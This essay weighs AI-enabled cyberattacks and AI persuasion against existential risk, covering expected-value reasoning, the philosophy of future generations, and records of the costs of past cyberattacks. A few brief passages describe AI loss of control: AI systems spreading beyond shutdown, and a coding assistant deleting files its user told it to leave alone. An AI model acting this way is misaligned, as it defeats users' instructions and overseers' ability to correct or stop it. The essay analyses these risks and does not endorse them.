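# Ranking AI-enabled cyber and persuasion harms against risks to civilisation's survival

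## What is being compared, and what a ranking decides

Artificial intelligence can help people break into computer systems and change what other people believe and do. Some researchers also fear that AI could wipe out humanity or damage civilisation so badly that it never recovers. An AI laboratory, government department or charitable funder may take all these dangers seriously but have limited staff and money. It then has to decide how to divide them between work on AI-enabled cyberattacks and persuasion and work on threats to civilisation's survival.

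Some of the disagreement over how to rank these risks is about facts, such as how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Some of it is confusion, because people say that one risk ranks above another without saying whether they expect it to do more damage, think its worst case is worse, or believe that extra work on it would do more good. The three can give opposite rankings.

### The three risks

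An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems that AI plans, carries out or makes materially easier, whether or not a person directs it. In an everyday case, a thief uses a chatbot to write an email that convinces an accounts clerk to hand over a password. In an extreme case, destructive software cuts a water company off from its own control systems. The British government now plans for an attack of that kind, from which recovery could take several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The scenario does not depend on AI, but the UK Government says in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) that AI can make cyberattacks faster and open them to less skilled attackers.

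AI persuasion is the use of AI to change beliefs or behaviour. Much of it is harmless or welcome, as when a chatbot persuades someone to see a doctor. EU rules and some companies call the harmful form "harmful manipulation". An everyday example is a sales bot that wears a customer down until he buys insurance he does not need. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an extreme case, in which malicious actors use persuasive AI to spread propaganda and erode a society's shared sense of reality.

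An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or lock-in that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term prospects. (A lock-in is an arrangement that nobody can later undo, such as a worldwide dictatorship with perfect surveillance.) Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe from a given source. In debates about AI, the source that gets most attention is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. In a related everyday failure, a coding assistant deletes files that its user told it to leave alone, and the user restores them from a backup. In the extreme case, AI systems spread beyond the reach of anyone who could switch them off, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its say over the future.

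Ranking cyberattacks and persuasion against existential catastrophe compares actions with an outcome. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates the two. His list of six risks includes both cyber offence and loss of control, and he uses "existential" for the subset of catastrophic risks that threaten humanity's long-term potential. A cyberattack does direct harm, but it may also make an existential catastrophe more likely, in which case it is an existential risk factor. Someone who calls hacking minor compared with extinction has usually counted only the direct harm.

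### A ladder of severity

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a 2013 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, charts misfortunes by scope (how many people they affect, over how many generations) and severity (how badly). A car theft and a fatal crash may each affect one person, but the crash is more severe because the victim cannot recover. Existential risks are in the far corner of the chart because they are crushing for all or nearly all future generations. Four levels are enough for comparing AI risks.

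The lowest level is harm to individuals, such as tricking a clerk into revealing a password or selling someone useless insurance. No single fraud of this kind is a disaster, though a million of them may add up to an enormous loss.

The next category is national disaster, for which the British government has published figures. Its *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, lists emergencies to plan for and grades their impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). Cyberattacks on water, data centres and police systems get the middle grade, "moderate". According to Infosecurity Magazine, that grade means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. In an earlier edition, "catastrophic" meant more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage, as ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reported.

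The meaning of "catastrophic" therefore varies between sources. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. Chin gives several million deaths as an example. A million deaths is a thousand times the earlier British figure, but only about one person in eight thousand worldwide. The survey's financial threshold is close to the British one, and a disaster that killed nobody could meet it. A claim that experts expect a "catastrophe" from AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which meaning they had in mind.

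A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage worldwide, but civilisation can recover from it, as it did from the Black Death. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Black Death's toll at 200 million, which is at the high end of the usual estimates, and equate that to four billion deaths in today's population.

Existential catastrophe is the top rung, and it differs from the rung below in being permanent, whatever the death toll. A permanent worldwide tyranny that killed few people could therefore rank above a pandemic that killed half of humanity but left survivors who rebuilt. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, however, confines "existential risk" to human extinction, which would exclude the tyranny. Philosophers disagree about the definition too. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether "existential catastrophe"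 should mean a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. On the expected-value reading, an event that makes a good future far less likely can count as an existential catastrophe even if that future happens anyway.

*A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the technology-ethics institute IEET, objects that an earlier version of Bostrom's chart mixes space and time on a single axis. The chart has no place for an inheritable mutation, which begins with one person and passes down the generations. The four-rung ladder has the same flaw, because the lower rungs are separated by how widely a harm spreads and the top one is set apart by how long it lasts. The ladder is still usable for AI risks, provided nobody assumes that a small event must have short-lived effects.

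### Expected value, counterfactual risk and marginal value

The rungs measure the size of a disaster but not its likelihood. Expected value combines the two by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose an attack on hospitals has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths. A wave of fraud that is certain to drive 300 people to their deaths has a lower expected toll, even though there is a 99% chance that it kills more people than the attack.

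That sum can mislead when a catastrophe has more than one cause. Counterfactual risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens and would not have happened if this one problem had been solved. Say there is a 2% chance that AI propaganda helps to start a world war. In three out of four of those cases, the governments were so close to fighting that something else would have started the war. Solving propaganda prevents the war only in the remaining quarter, so the counterfactual risk from propaganda is 0.5%. The other 1.5% is overdetermined, meaning that the war has several sufficient causes and removing one would not prevent it. An analyst who attributes the full 2% to propaganda, and then attributes the same wars to each of their other causes, will count them several times.

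Marginal value is how much good one more unit of money or work does. Suppose one problem will kill 10,000 people, 5,000 people already work on it, and one more recruit would save one life. A second problem will kill 500 people, three people work on it, and one more recruit would save ten lives. The next recruit should go to the smaller problem, but perhaps the hundredth should not, because others will have done the easy work by then.

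### Three ways to rank the same risks

These concepts let us rank risks by their total expected harm, by their worst possible outcome, or by how much good the next unit of work would do. The figures in the table are invented. They measure harm in deaths over ten years, with other losses converted into deaths.

| Invented figures | Cyberattacks | Persuasion | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from everyday cases | 40,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
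| Worst possible outcome | 1 million | 10 million | 8 billion |
| Chance of that outcome | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Total expected harm | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of that harm one more team removes | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harm one more team prevents | 5 | 100 | 20 |

The total expected harm is the everyday harm plus the worst outcome multiplied by its chance. For cyberattacks, that is 40,000 plus 1% of a million, or 50,000. Cyberattacks rank first on this measure, followed by loss of control and then persuasion. Ranking by worst outcome puts loss of control first, then persuasion, then cyberattacks. Ranking by how much harm one more team would prevent puts persuasion first, then loss of control, then cyberattacks. Because each measure puts a different risk first, three people could agree on every number in the table and still defend three different rankings.

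The last row is the relevant one for the laboratory with forty staff, because the laboratory has to decide where to assign its next people. Total expected harm is an input to that decision. It is also useful by itself, for instance to a government that wants to know which problem will do the most damage if nobody acts.

A ranking by worst outcome alone is much harder to defend, because it ignores probability. Bostrom thinks existential risk should dominate altruistic decisions, but he rejects the nearest formal rule, "maximin", which is the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action removes every chance of extinction, since a physical upheaval that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago might reach Earth tomorrow. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever anyone does, and following maximin means choosing whatever would be best if extinction were imminent.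 Bostrom points out that everyone should then start partying. His own rule is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. That rule does depend on probabilities, and the case for it rests on how much weight permanent loss deserves.

The invented rankings also change easily. If the chance of the worst outcome from loss of control rises to 1 in 1,000, its expected harm becomes 8 million deaths. One more team then prevents 8,000 deaths, and loss of control tops every ranking, even without counting future generations. Much of the dispute is over numbers like this one, which nobody can measure. The share of the expected harm that a team removes matters just as much. If nobody knows how to reduce a risk, that share is zero, and another team does no good however large the stakes.

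Rankings in actual use tend to mix criteria. The British register plots each risk by likelihood and impact, which brings it close to a ranking by expected harm. But it scores only a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after officials have set aside the highly unlikely ones. It also looks only two years ahead for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, and five years for accidents and natural hazards, according to the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition. A remote chance of extinction, or a danger that may arrive in fifteen years, is therefore excluded before scoring starts. These limits are sensible for emergency planning, such as deciding how many water tankers to keep ready. But they make the register poor evidence on whether cyberattacks matter more than human survival, because nobody scoring the risks is asked to compare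 the two.

### What "low priority" can mean

Giving a harm low priority means that scarce resources should go elsewhere first, but the harm may still be real and painful. The British cyberattack graded only "moderate" could still kill 200 people.

Ranking a risk lower may mean giving it less attention, as when two of an organisation's forty staff work on persuasion and twenty work on another risk. It may also mean giving it attention later. For example, a funder might hold money back because nobody yet knows what form a danger will take, and work done now might address the wrong problem. The risk can still be large in that case, and the funder should say what would make it start funding the work.

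A low ranking may also mean that someone else is already dealing with the harm. A charity can accept that bank fraud hurts people and still spend nothing on it, because banks already spend heavily on it. Governments divide work in this way too. The UK Government treats the evolving impact of AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that it assesses separately from sudden emergencies such as floods and terrorist attacks. In a written answer of 25 February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that loss-of-control scenarios are in a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers have therefore considered loss of control as well as the cyberattacks in the national register, though a place on another department's register does not guarantee staff or money.

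## Why permanent loss is given so much weight

Almost everyone agrees that a disaster that kills all of humanity is worse than one that kills nearly all of it. The case for putting existential risk first needs the stronger claim that it is so much worse that it outweighs a low probability. Most of that case comes from the philosophers Derek Parfit, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Critics have attacked nearly every step, and some of their objections are good but don't change the ranking.

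### From three outcomes to a rule

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believes most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater, because so much of history may still be to come. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history lasted one day, everything so far would take a fraction of a second.

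Parfit's argument assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could rebuild. About 82 million people would survive such a war today. If they and their descendants could never recover, humanity would also lose nearly all of its future, and most of the difference Parfit saw between that war and extinction would disappear.

The argument also requires a reason to care about losing a future that nobody has yet lived in. Parfit gives two, and a reader can accept either without the other. Classical utilitarians, who judge actions by the total happiness they produce, would regret the loss of the happiness that future people could have had. Other people see little value in a sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these areas would probably come in later centuries.

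Bostrom's 2013 paper takes Parfit's billion years, assumes that the Earth can support a billion people at a time, and arrives at 10^16 lives of ordinary length (ten million billion). Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom therefore proposes, as a rule of thumb, maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He calls this "maxipok", short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome". He also once wrote that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", but as Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* points out, he was describing what follows for risk-neutral total utilitarians. Few voters or charity trustees are utilitarians of this kind, who want the largest possible sum of well-being and see a 1% chance of saving a hundred lives as exactly as good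 as saving one life for certain.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, stresses that existential catastrophes allow no second chances. People normally make dangerous technology safer by trial and error. A hospital that loses its records to hackers can improve its defences, and other hospitals can copy them, but nobody would survive an extinction to apply its lessons.

Ord uses the Soviet submarine B-59 to show how narrowly disaster can be avoided. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, its captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. Their agreement would have been enough to launch it on any of the other three submarines in the flotilla, but B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, and he refused.

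The lack of second chances is a reason to act early, but it does not show that any particular threat is real or that anyone can do something about it. In the earlier paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom judges how serious a risk is partly by whether it has a substantial probability and whether people can change that probability.

### The comparison on present lives alone

Extinction risk can outweigh a much more likely harm even without counting future generations. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a 0.1% chance that AI kills all of them would mean 8.2 million expected deaths. A 10% chance of an AI-enabled cyber disaster that kills 10,000 people would mean 1,000. In this example, expected deaths from extinction are 8,200 times higher, even though the cyber disaster is a hundred times more likely.

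Both probabilities are assumptions, and analysts disagree widely about the real chance of extinction, but the gap between the two risks leaves a lot of room for error. For the risks to be equal, the chance of extinction would have to fall to 1 in 8.2 million, or the cyber disaster would have to kill 82 million people at the same 10% probability, which is roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 100 million should rank this cyber disaster first, and the dispute with them is about facts, not ethics.

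The sum also leaves out any link between the two disasters. If the cyber disaster raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 8.2 million, its expected deaths would double.

Counting only present lives, however, gives no special weight to permanence. Parfit's 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and killing everyone else would add only 82 million, so the gap between peace and the war becomes larger than the gap between the war and extinction. A pandemic that kills half of humanity is half as bad as extinction, even if the survivors rebuild everything within a century. A permanent tyranny that kills nobody counts as no loss. Anyone who puts extinction first only because of how many living people it would kill should therefore worry nearly as much about the larger global catastrophes.

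### What future generations add

The philosopher William MacAskill cautiously estimates that 99.5% of human life is still ahead, even if humanity lasts only about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and the population falls to a tenth of its present size. That is roughly ten trillion lives, so a 0.1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. The expected loss from the cyber disaster stays at about 1,000 lives, provided that civilisation recovers from it.

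These sums assume that future lives will be worth living. Someone who expects more misery than happiness in the long run will give the future a negative value, so for them a larger future weakens the case for survival. Parfit and Ord are both hopeful on this point, and the argument holds only if they are right.

### People who may never be born

Many people feel that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad only for the people it kills, because people who never exist cannot suffer from missing out. Ord once found this thought comforting, according to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books. The reviewer complains that Ord never properly explains why the living should make sacrifices for people who would otherwise never exist.

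The usual reply starts from cases where ignoring future people looks plainly wrong. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, and the radiation kills and injures thousands of people. None of them existed when he skipped the check, but most of us would say he harmed them.

A person-affecting view can handle the technician's case, because the same people would have been born whatever he did. It has more trouble when a choice affects who is born. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, a part of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit observes that each of us exists only because of when we were conceived. A national energy policy changes where people work and whom they meet, so after two centuries different people will be alive because of it. If the policy causes a leak, the victims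 would never have existed without the policy. As long as their lives were worth living overall, the policy was not worse for any of them, and a strict person-affecting view implies that it harmed nobody.

This awkward result is a good reason to reject the strict version of the view. It does not establish that failing to create happy people is a loss, and the argument about extinction depends on that claim. A person can believe that we must not poison future people and also that we have no duty to ensure that any exist. Philosophers have argued about this for forty years without settling it. The dispute matters less in practice than it seems to, because a person-affecting view still counts the 8.2 million expected deaths.

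Discounting is a different way of shrinking the future. A discount rate reduces the weight of a benefit or loss for every year that passes before it arrives. Parfit has no objection to using one for sums of money when there is inflation, but he does object to using one for lives. At 5% a year, he writes, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, a conclusion he calls outrageous. (With annual compounding the figure is nearer 285 million, and it takes about 425 years to reach a billion. His objection survives the correction.)

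Parfit suspects that people who discount future lives have other concerns. Some distrust distant forecasts, but that is a reason to give less weight to any doubtful forecast, whatever its date. Some expect later generations to be richer, which is a reason to give less to rich people whenever they live. Others feel that no generation should have to make unlimited sacrifices for its successors. This limit on moral duty is plausible, but it does not make a later death matter less. Parfit finds the argument from investment the hardest to assess. Money that earns a return can do more good later, so an early benefit may be worth more than a late one. This affects when to spend money, but lives cannot be invested to earn a return.

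Suppose a reader discounts future lives at 5% a year anyway. About 130 million babies are born each year, and at that rate an endless series of such years is worth only 2.6 billion lives today. Future lives then no longer have astronomical value, and together they count for less than the people already alive. Extinction still ranks above the cyber disaster if both happen in the same year, because discounting shrinks both by the same proportion. The cyber disaster would rank first only if extinction came more than about 185 years later.

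### If every century is dangerous

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count in full, but objects that there may not be many of them. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that a high level of existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. People who campaign against existential risk usually say that it is high and assume that this strengthens their case.

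Suppose civilisation faces a 20% chance of extinction every century, forever. It will last five centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk adds 20 percentage points to the chance of getting those five centuries, which is worth one century. If the risk is only 1% per century, civilisation will last a hundred centuries on average, and removing this century's risk adds one percentage point to the chance of getting them, which is also worth one century. In general, if the risk is *r* per century, getting through this one is worth 1/*r* centuries, and removing this century's risk gains *r* × 1/*r* = 1 century. That value is nowhere near astronomical, and, as Thorstad says of his simple model, it does not depend on how high the risk is.

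No single project removes a whole century's risk. If a laboratory cuts this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points, it gains humanity an expected ten years when the risk is 1% per century, but only six months when it is 20%. The cut is worth less when background risk is high because humanity, if saved from AI, is likely to die out from something else soon afterwards. Thorstad later argued that mistakes in the leading models inflate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude, according to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*.

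The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. Ord hopes that humanity will reach "existential security", a state in which the risk is low and stays low. If the risk is 20% this century and 1 in 10,000 in each later one, then humanity will last another 10,000 centuries on average if it survives this one, and the same cut of 0.1 percentage points adds ten centuries to its expected future. Thorstad calls the idea that the danger is temporary the "time of perils" hypothesis. He says on the blog Practical Ethics that it is the only viable way to combine high risk now with astronomical value from reducing it. The risk has to fall soon, to a very low level, and stay there more or less for ever.

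Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agrees with Thorstad that dealing with individual risks will not be enough to bring the overall risk down, and suggests that settling other worlds might. Distant settlements would probably not all die in the same war or pandemic, but they would be less protected from hostile AI systems, which could travel too. The time of perils hypothesis is a forecast about thousands of years, with no track record to support it, and anyone who uses the astronomical figures is relying on it.

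The comparison with the cyber disaster needs much less. The table below combines the same 0.1% chance of extinction with four sizes of future. The last column shows the chance of extinction that would equal the cyber disaster's 1,000 expected deaths.

| Which lives count | Lives lost in an extinction | Expected loss at a 0.1% chance | Chance at which the two risks tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 billion | 8.2 million | 1 in 8.2 million |
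| Five centuries of ten billion lives each (20% risk per century) | 50 billion | 50 million | 1 in 50 million |
| A million years at a tenth of today's population | 10 trillion | 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| A billion years at a billion people | 10 million billion | 10 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion |

Even with a 20% risk in every century, extinction is 50,000 times worse than the cyber disaster. Thorstad's argument greatly weakens the claim that existential risk outweighs everything else combined, but it does not make a cyber disaster of this size comparable to extinction.

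### Tiny chances of vast stakes

The bottom row of the table looks unfair because it seems to rank extinction above the cyber disaster without any evidence about AI. Ranking the cyber disaster first would require putting the chance of extinction from AI below 1 in 10 trillion, and nobody can be that confident about a new technology.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion lives in return. Even if you think there is only one chance in a trillion that he is honest, handing over the wallet saves a thousand lives in expectation. Nearly everyone would keep the wallet. If they are right to, multiplying probabilities by stakes gives the wrong answer in some extreme cases, and an argument for AI safety that relies on the same multiplication could be wrong for the same reason.

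Ignoring small chances is not a good solution, and Parfit lists it among five "mistakes in moral mathematics". The chance of dying on a short car journey is below one in a million, but seat belts are sensible because people make so many journeys. A cut-off would also be easy to abuse, since anyone can divide a 1% risk into ten thousand scenarios with a chance of one in a million each and then ignore them all. Neither point resolves the case of the mugger, who makes his offer only once, and nobody has a fully satisfying answer to it.

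The case for worrying about extinction does not have to rely on tiny probabilities. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. That may be far too high, but insurers and aircraft engineers deal every day with probabilities as low as 0.1%. The chance that one particular team makes the difference may be minute, but so is the chance that one vote decides a national election, and people usually still consider voting reasonable.

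Pascal's mugging is a good reason to distrust any argument that begins "even if there is only a one in a trillion chance", especially when somebody turns to that argument after failing to defend an estimate of 1%.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

The astronomical figures also pose a problem for governments. By Bostrom's numbers, reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, so a government that took them literally should be willing to sacrifice tens of millions of its own citizens for that reduction. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) say that the argument "overshoots" because it justifies extreme sacrifices by the present generation as well as more work on preventing catastrophes. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use it to guide policy.

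They also think that governments don't need to consider people who are not yet born to justify spending on preventing catastrophes. Standard cost-benefit analysis, which officials already use for road safety and clean air, implies that governments should spend much more on this than they do. Suppose a country has 340 million citizens and values each expected death it prevents at $10 million. Reducing the chance that all of them die by 0.1 percentage points saves 340,000 expected lives, worth $3.4 trillion. A government could spend a great deal on AI safety before the costs exceeded that.

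Citizens may also care about later generations, and Shulman and Thornley would let governments also spend whatever people are willing to pay out of altruism. Ord disagrees that going further would demand too much of people alive today. He replies that many moral views regard it as especially bad for a generation to end humanity, and that a government can give weight to this without ruining the people it governs.

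The choice of method can determine whether protection against cyberattacks is funded. Suppose the cyber disaster's 1,000 expected deaths would all fall in the same country, and preventing them is worth $10 billion. A security programme that halves them for $1 billion would easily pass a cost-benefit test and be funded alongside the work on extinction. Under maxipok, its supporters would have to show that it made an existential catastrophe less likely, and saving 500 people would count for almost nothing. However, cost-benefit analysis gives very little weight to harm that falls mainly on later generations, such as a permanent tyranny, and it still requires an estimate of the chance of extinction.

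### Survival or a good future

Maxipok counts every future without an existential catastrophe as OK, whether it is mediocre or wonderful. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Against Maxipok* that the rule depends on "Dichotomy", their name for the assumption that nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. If that is true, only the chance of a near-best future is worth changing, but if many futures fall somewhere in between, improving a middling one is also valuable.

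In an example from Forethought's newsletter, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Humanity would get 95% of the full value for certain instead of a 99% chance of all of it. Somebody who cares only about existential risk should support the world government, even though the expected result is worse.

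*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) models the value of the future as Surviving multiplied by Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is how good the future is expected to be if humanity survives. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two points. Making the future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points and 36 times as large.

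That ratio depends heavily on the 10%. If the future we are heading for is half as good as the best one, the ratio falls to four, and if it is 90% as good, survival is worth more than twice as much as flourishing. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend a low figure by arguing that a great future is a narrow target, which even a rich civilisation could miss through a grave moral error. But nobody knows what the best feasible future looks like, so nobody can measure how far short of it we are likely to fall.

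It is also unclear what anyone should do about it. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, according to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*. He and Trammell conclude only that work on flourishing has comparable priority to work on survival, a much weaker claim than 36 to 1.

This debate matters more for AI persuasion than for cyberattacks. In the model, a permanent 1% cut in the quality of the future is as bad as a 1% cut in the chance of having one. If AI persuasion were certain to make the whole future 1% worse, that would be about ten times as bad as a 0.1% chance of extinction, even if nobody died. Under maxipok, this loss would not count, because a future that is 99% as good is still comfortably OK.

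The harm done by persuasion is often reversible. Propaganda campaigns end, voters change their minds, and governments that lie their way into office usually lose it again. The harm can last when persuasion influences a decision that later generations cannot easily undo. Such decisions, according to MacAskill and Assadi, include which values developers build into very powerful AI systems and how the first global institutions are designed. A persuasive AI system that skewed the charter of such an institution could matter for centuries, unlike one that sells useless insurance.

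Persuasion could also do harm more gradually, by weakening people's ability to notice mistakes. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread, and that truth helps more in a culture of rigorous, rational debate. AI systems that could talk people into false beliefs as easily as true ones would reduce truth's advantage. But they might also talk people out of cruel beliefs that would otherwise have lasted, so it is uncertain whether the long-run effect would be good or bad. Anyone who ranks persuasion above cyberattacks on these grounds has to show how it would change a lasting decision, and why the change would probably be for the worse.

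## How much damage AI-enabled cyberattacks do directly

No real cyberattack has killed anywhere near 10,000 people, the death toll in the last section's hypothetical disaster. Cyberattacks have caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage since the late 1990s, but officials have attributed almost no deaths to them. Hackers did most of this damage without AI, so the record doesn't show how much worse AI will make cyberattacks.

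### The record so far

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 "catastrophic" cyber events between 1998 and 2024. Each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars, and together they cost about $356 billion. The table shows the two most expensive, the two best known and the four most recent.

| Event | What happened | Published estimates | Johansmeyer's choice, in 2025 dollars |
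|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig, 2003 | Email worm | $30–37.1 billion | $73 billion |
| MyDoom, 2004 | Email worm | $4–38.5 billion | $72.8 billion |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Ransomware that spread worldwide | $4 billion | $5.2 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Data-destroying attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide | $3–57 billion | $13 billion |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Mass data theft through file-transfer software | $1–15.8 billion | $1 billion |
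| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Ransomware at a US medical-payments company | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| CDK, 2024 | Ransomware at a software supplier to car dealers | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update to security software | $1–5.4 billion | $1.7 billion |

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* reports that the ransomware WannaCry, which appeared on 12 May 2017, hit victims in 150 countries, including hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya followed in June. It looked like ransomware, but Russian military intelligence had designed it to destroy data, so paying did not help. According to Knake of the Council on Foreign Relations, the shipping company Maersk alone reported losing $200–300 million. The usual estimate of the total damage is the White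 House's $10 billion, not adjusted for inflation. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts the damage inside Ukraine, the intended target, at only $560 million, or about 6% of that total.

All these figures are rough, as Johansmeyer admits. He worked from 93 estimates in 20 sources, several of which were popular articles that probably copied their numbers from one another. For a 1998 virus called Chernobyl, the only range he found was $250 million to "several billion", and he settled on $1 billion. More than half of the $356 billion comes from three worms, SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, and his figures for them follow estimates by mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, so it is evidence about how much one supplier's failure can cost, not about hackers.

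Johansmeyer replies that the total is modest even if the sources exaggerated. He puts the cost of natural disasters in 2024 at $320 billion. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026), the slides for a January talk, gives $635.8 billion for the same year. Depending on the figure used, 27 years of major cyber events cost about as much as six to thirteen months of natural disasters. No event in the catalogue reached the $100 billion that the survey of 272 AI experts used as an example of a catastrophe.

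The catalogue leaves out attacks on a single company, which can be just as expensive. In 2025, hackers stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion. The catalogue also leaves out everyday crime. In 2024, victims reported $16.6 billion of losses, mostly from fraud, to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. That is almost four times the combined cost of the catalogue's three events from that year. Everyday crime may therefore account for more of the total harm than the famous attacks do.

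### Deaths

It is hard to prove that a cyberattack killed somebody. In September 2020, ransomware forced the University Hospital in Düsseldorf to turn away an ambulance, and the patient died after a longer journey to another city. Prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. A year later, the King's College Hospital NHS trust confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

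Official findings like this one probably miss most of the deaths, because death certificates rarely mention a delayed scan or a missing record. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay instead used American insurance records to measure how death rates changed at hospitals under attack. They estimated that from 2016 to 2021 ransomware killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Even if the figure for all patients were several times higher, six years of attacks on US hospitals would have killed about as many people as one "moderate" emergency on the British scale.

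### Modelled extremes

A short record is a poor guide to the worst case, so insurers also model attacks that have never happened. In a scenario that the insurance market Lloyd's of London published in 2023, hackers disrupt a major financial payments system, and world economic output falls $3.5 trillion below its expected path over five years. That figure is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The world produces more than $500 trillion of goods and services in five years, so the average loss is less than 1% of output.

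An earlier Lloyd's scenario, from 2015, assumes that attackers damage 50 generators and leave 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. The cost ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, and the modellers expected some deaths as safety systems failed. The University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy* summarises another exercise, in which ransomware hits 600,000 businesses within 24 hours and costs almost $200 billion.

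Johansmeyer finds such extreme predictions hard to believe because they extrapolate so far from so little data. The $3.5 trillion attack would cost ten times as much as everything in his catalogue combined. The modellers also choose how many systems fail and for how long, and those choices determine most of the loss. The scenarios are still useful as a deliberately pessimistic input to the ranking.

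Suppose that the $3.5 trillion attack were certain to happen. At $10 million per life, the value in the earlier cost-benefit example, its cost would be equivalent to 350,000 deaths. A 0.1% chance of extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths, about 23 times as many. Someone who counts only people alive today should rank this attack above extinction if they put the chance of extinction from AI below about 1 in 23,000. That threshold is much higher than the 1 in 8.2 million for the cyber disaster in the last section, but it assumes that the attack is certain and relies on an insurer's worst-case estimate of the damage.

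### AI in real attacks

It is hard to say how much of the damage so far is due to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links AI to faster and larger attacks but treats its effect on the number of attacks as unknown, since better detection could also explain a rise in recorded attacks. According to Parameter, Anthropic said in November 2025 that hackers possibly linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool in an espionage campaign, which the company interrupted.

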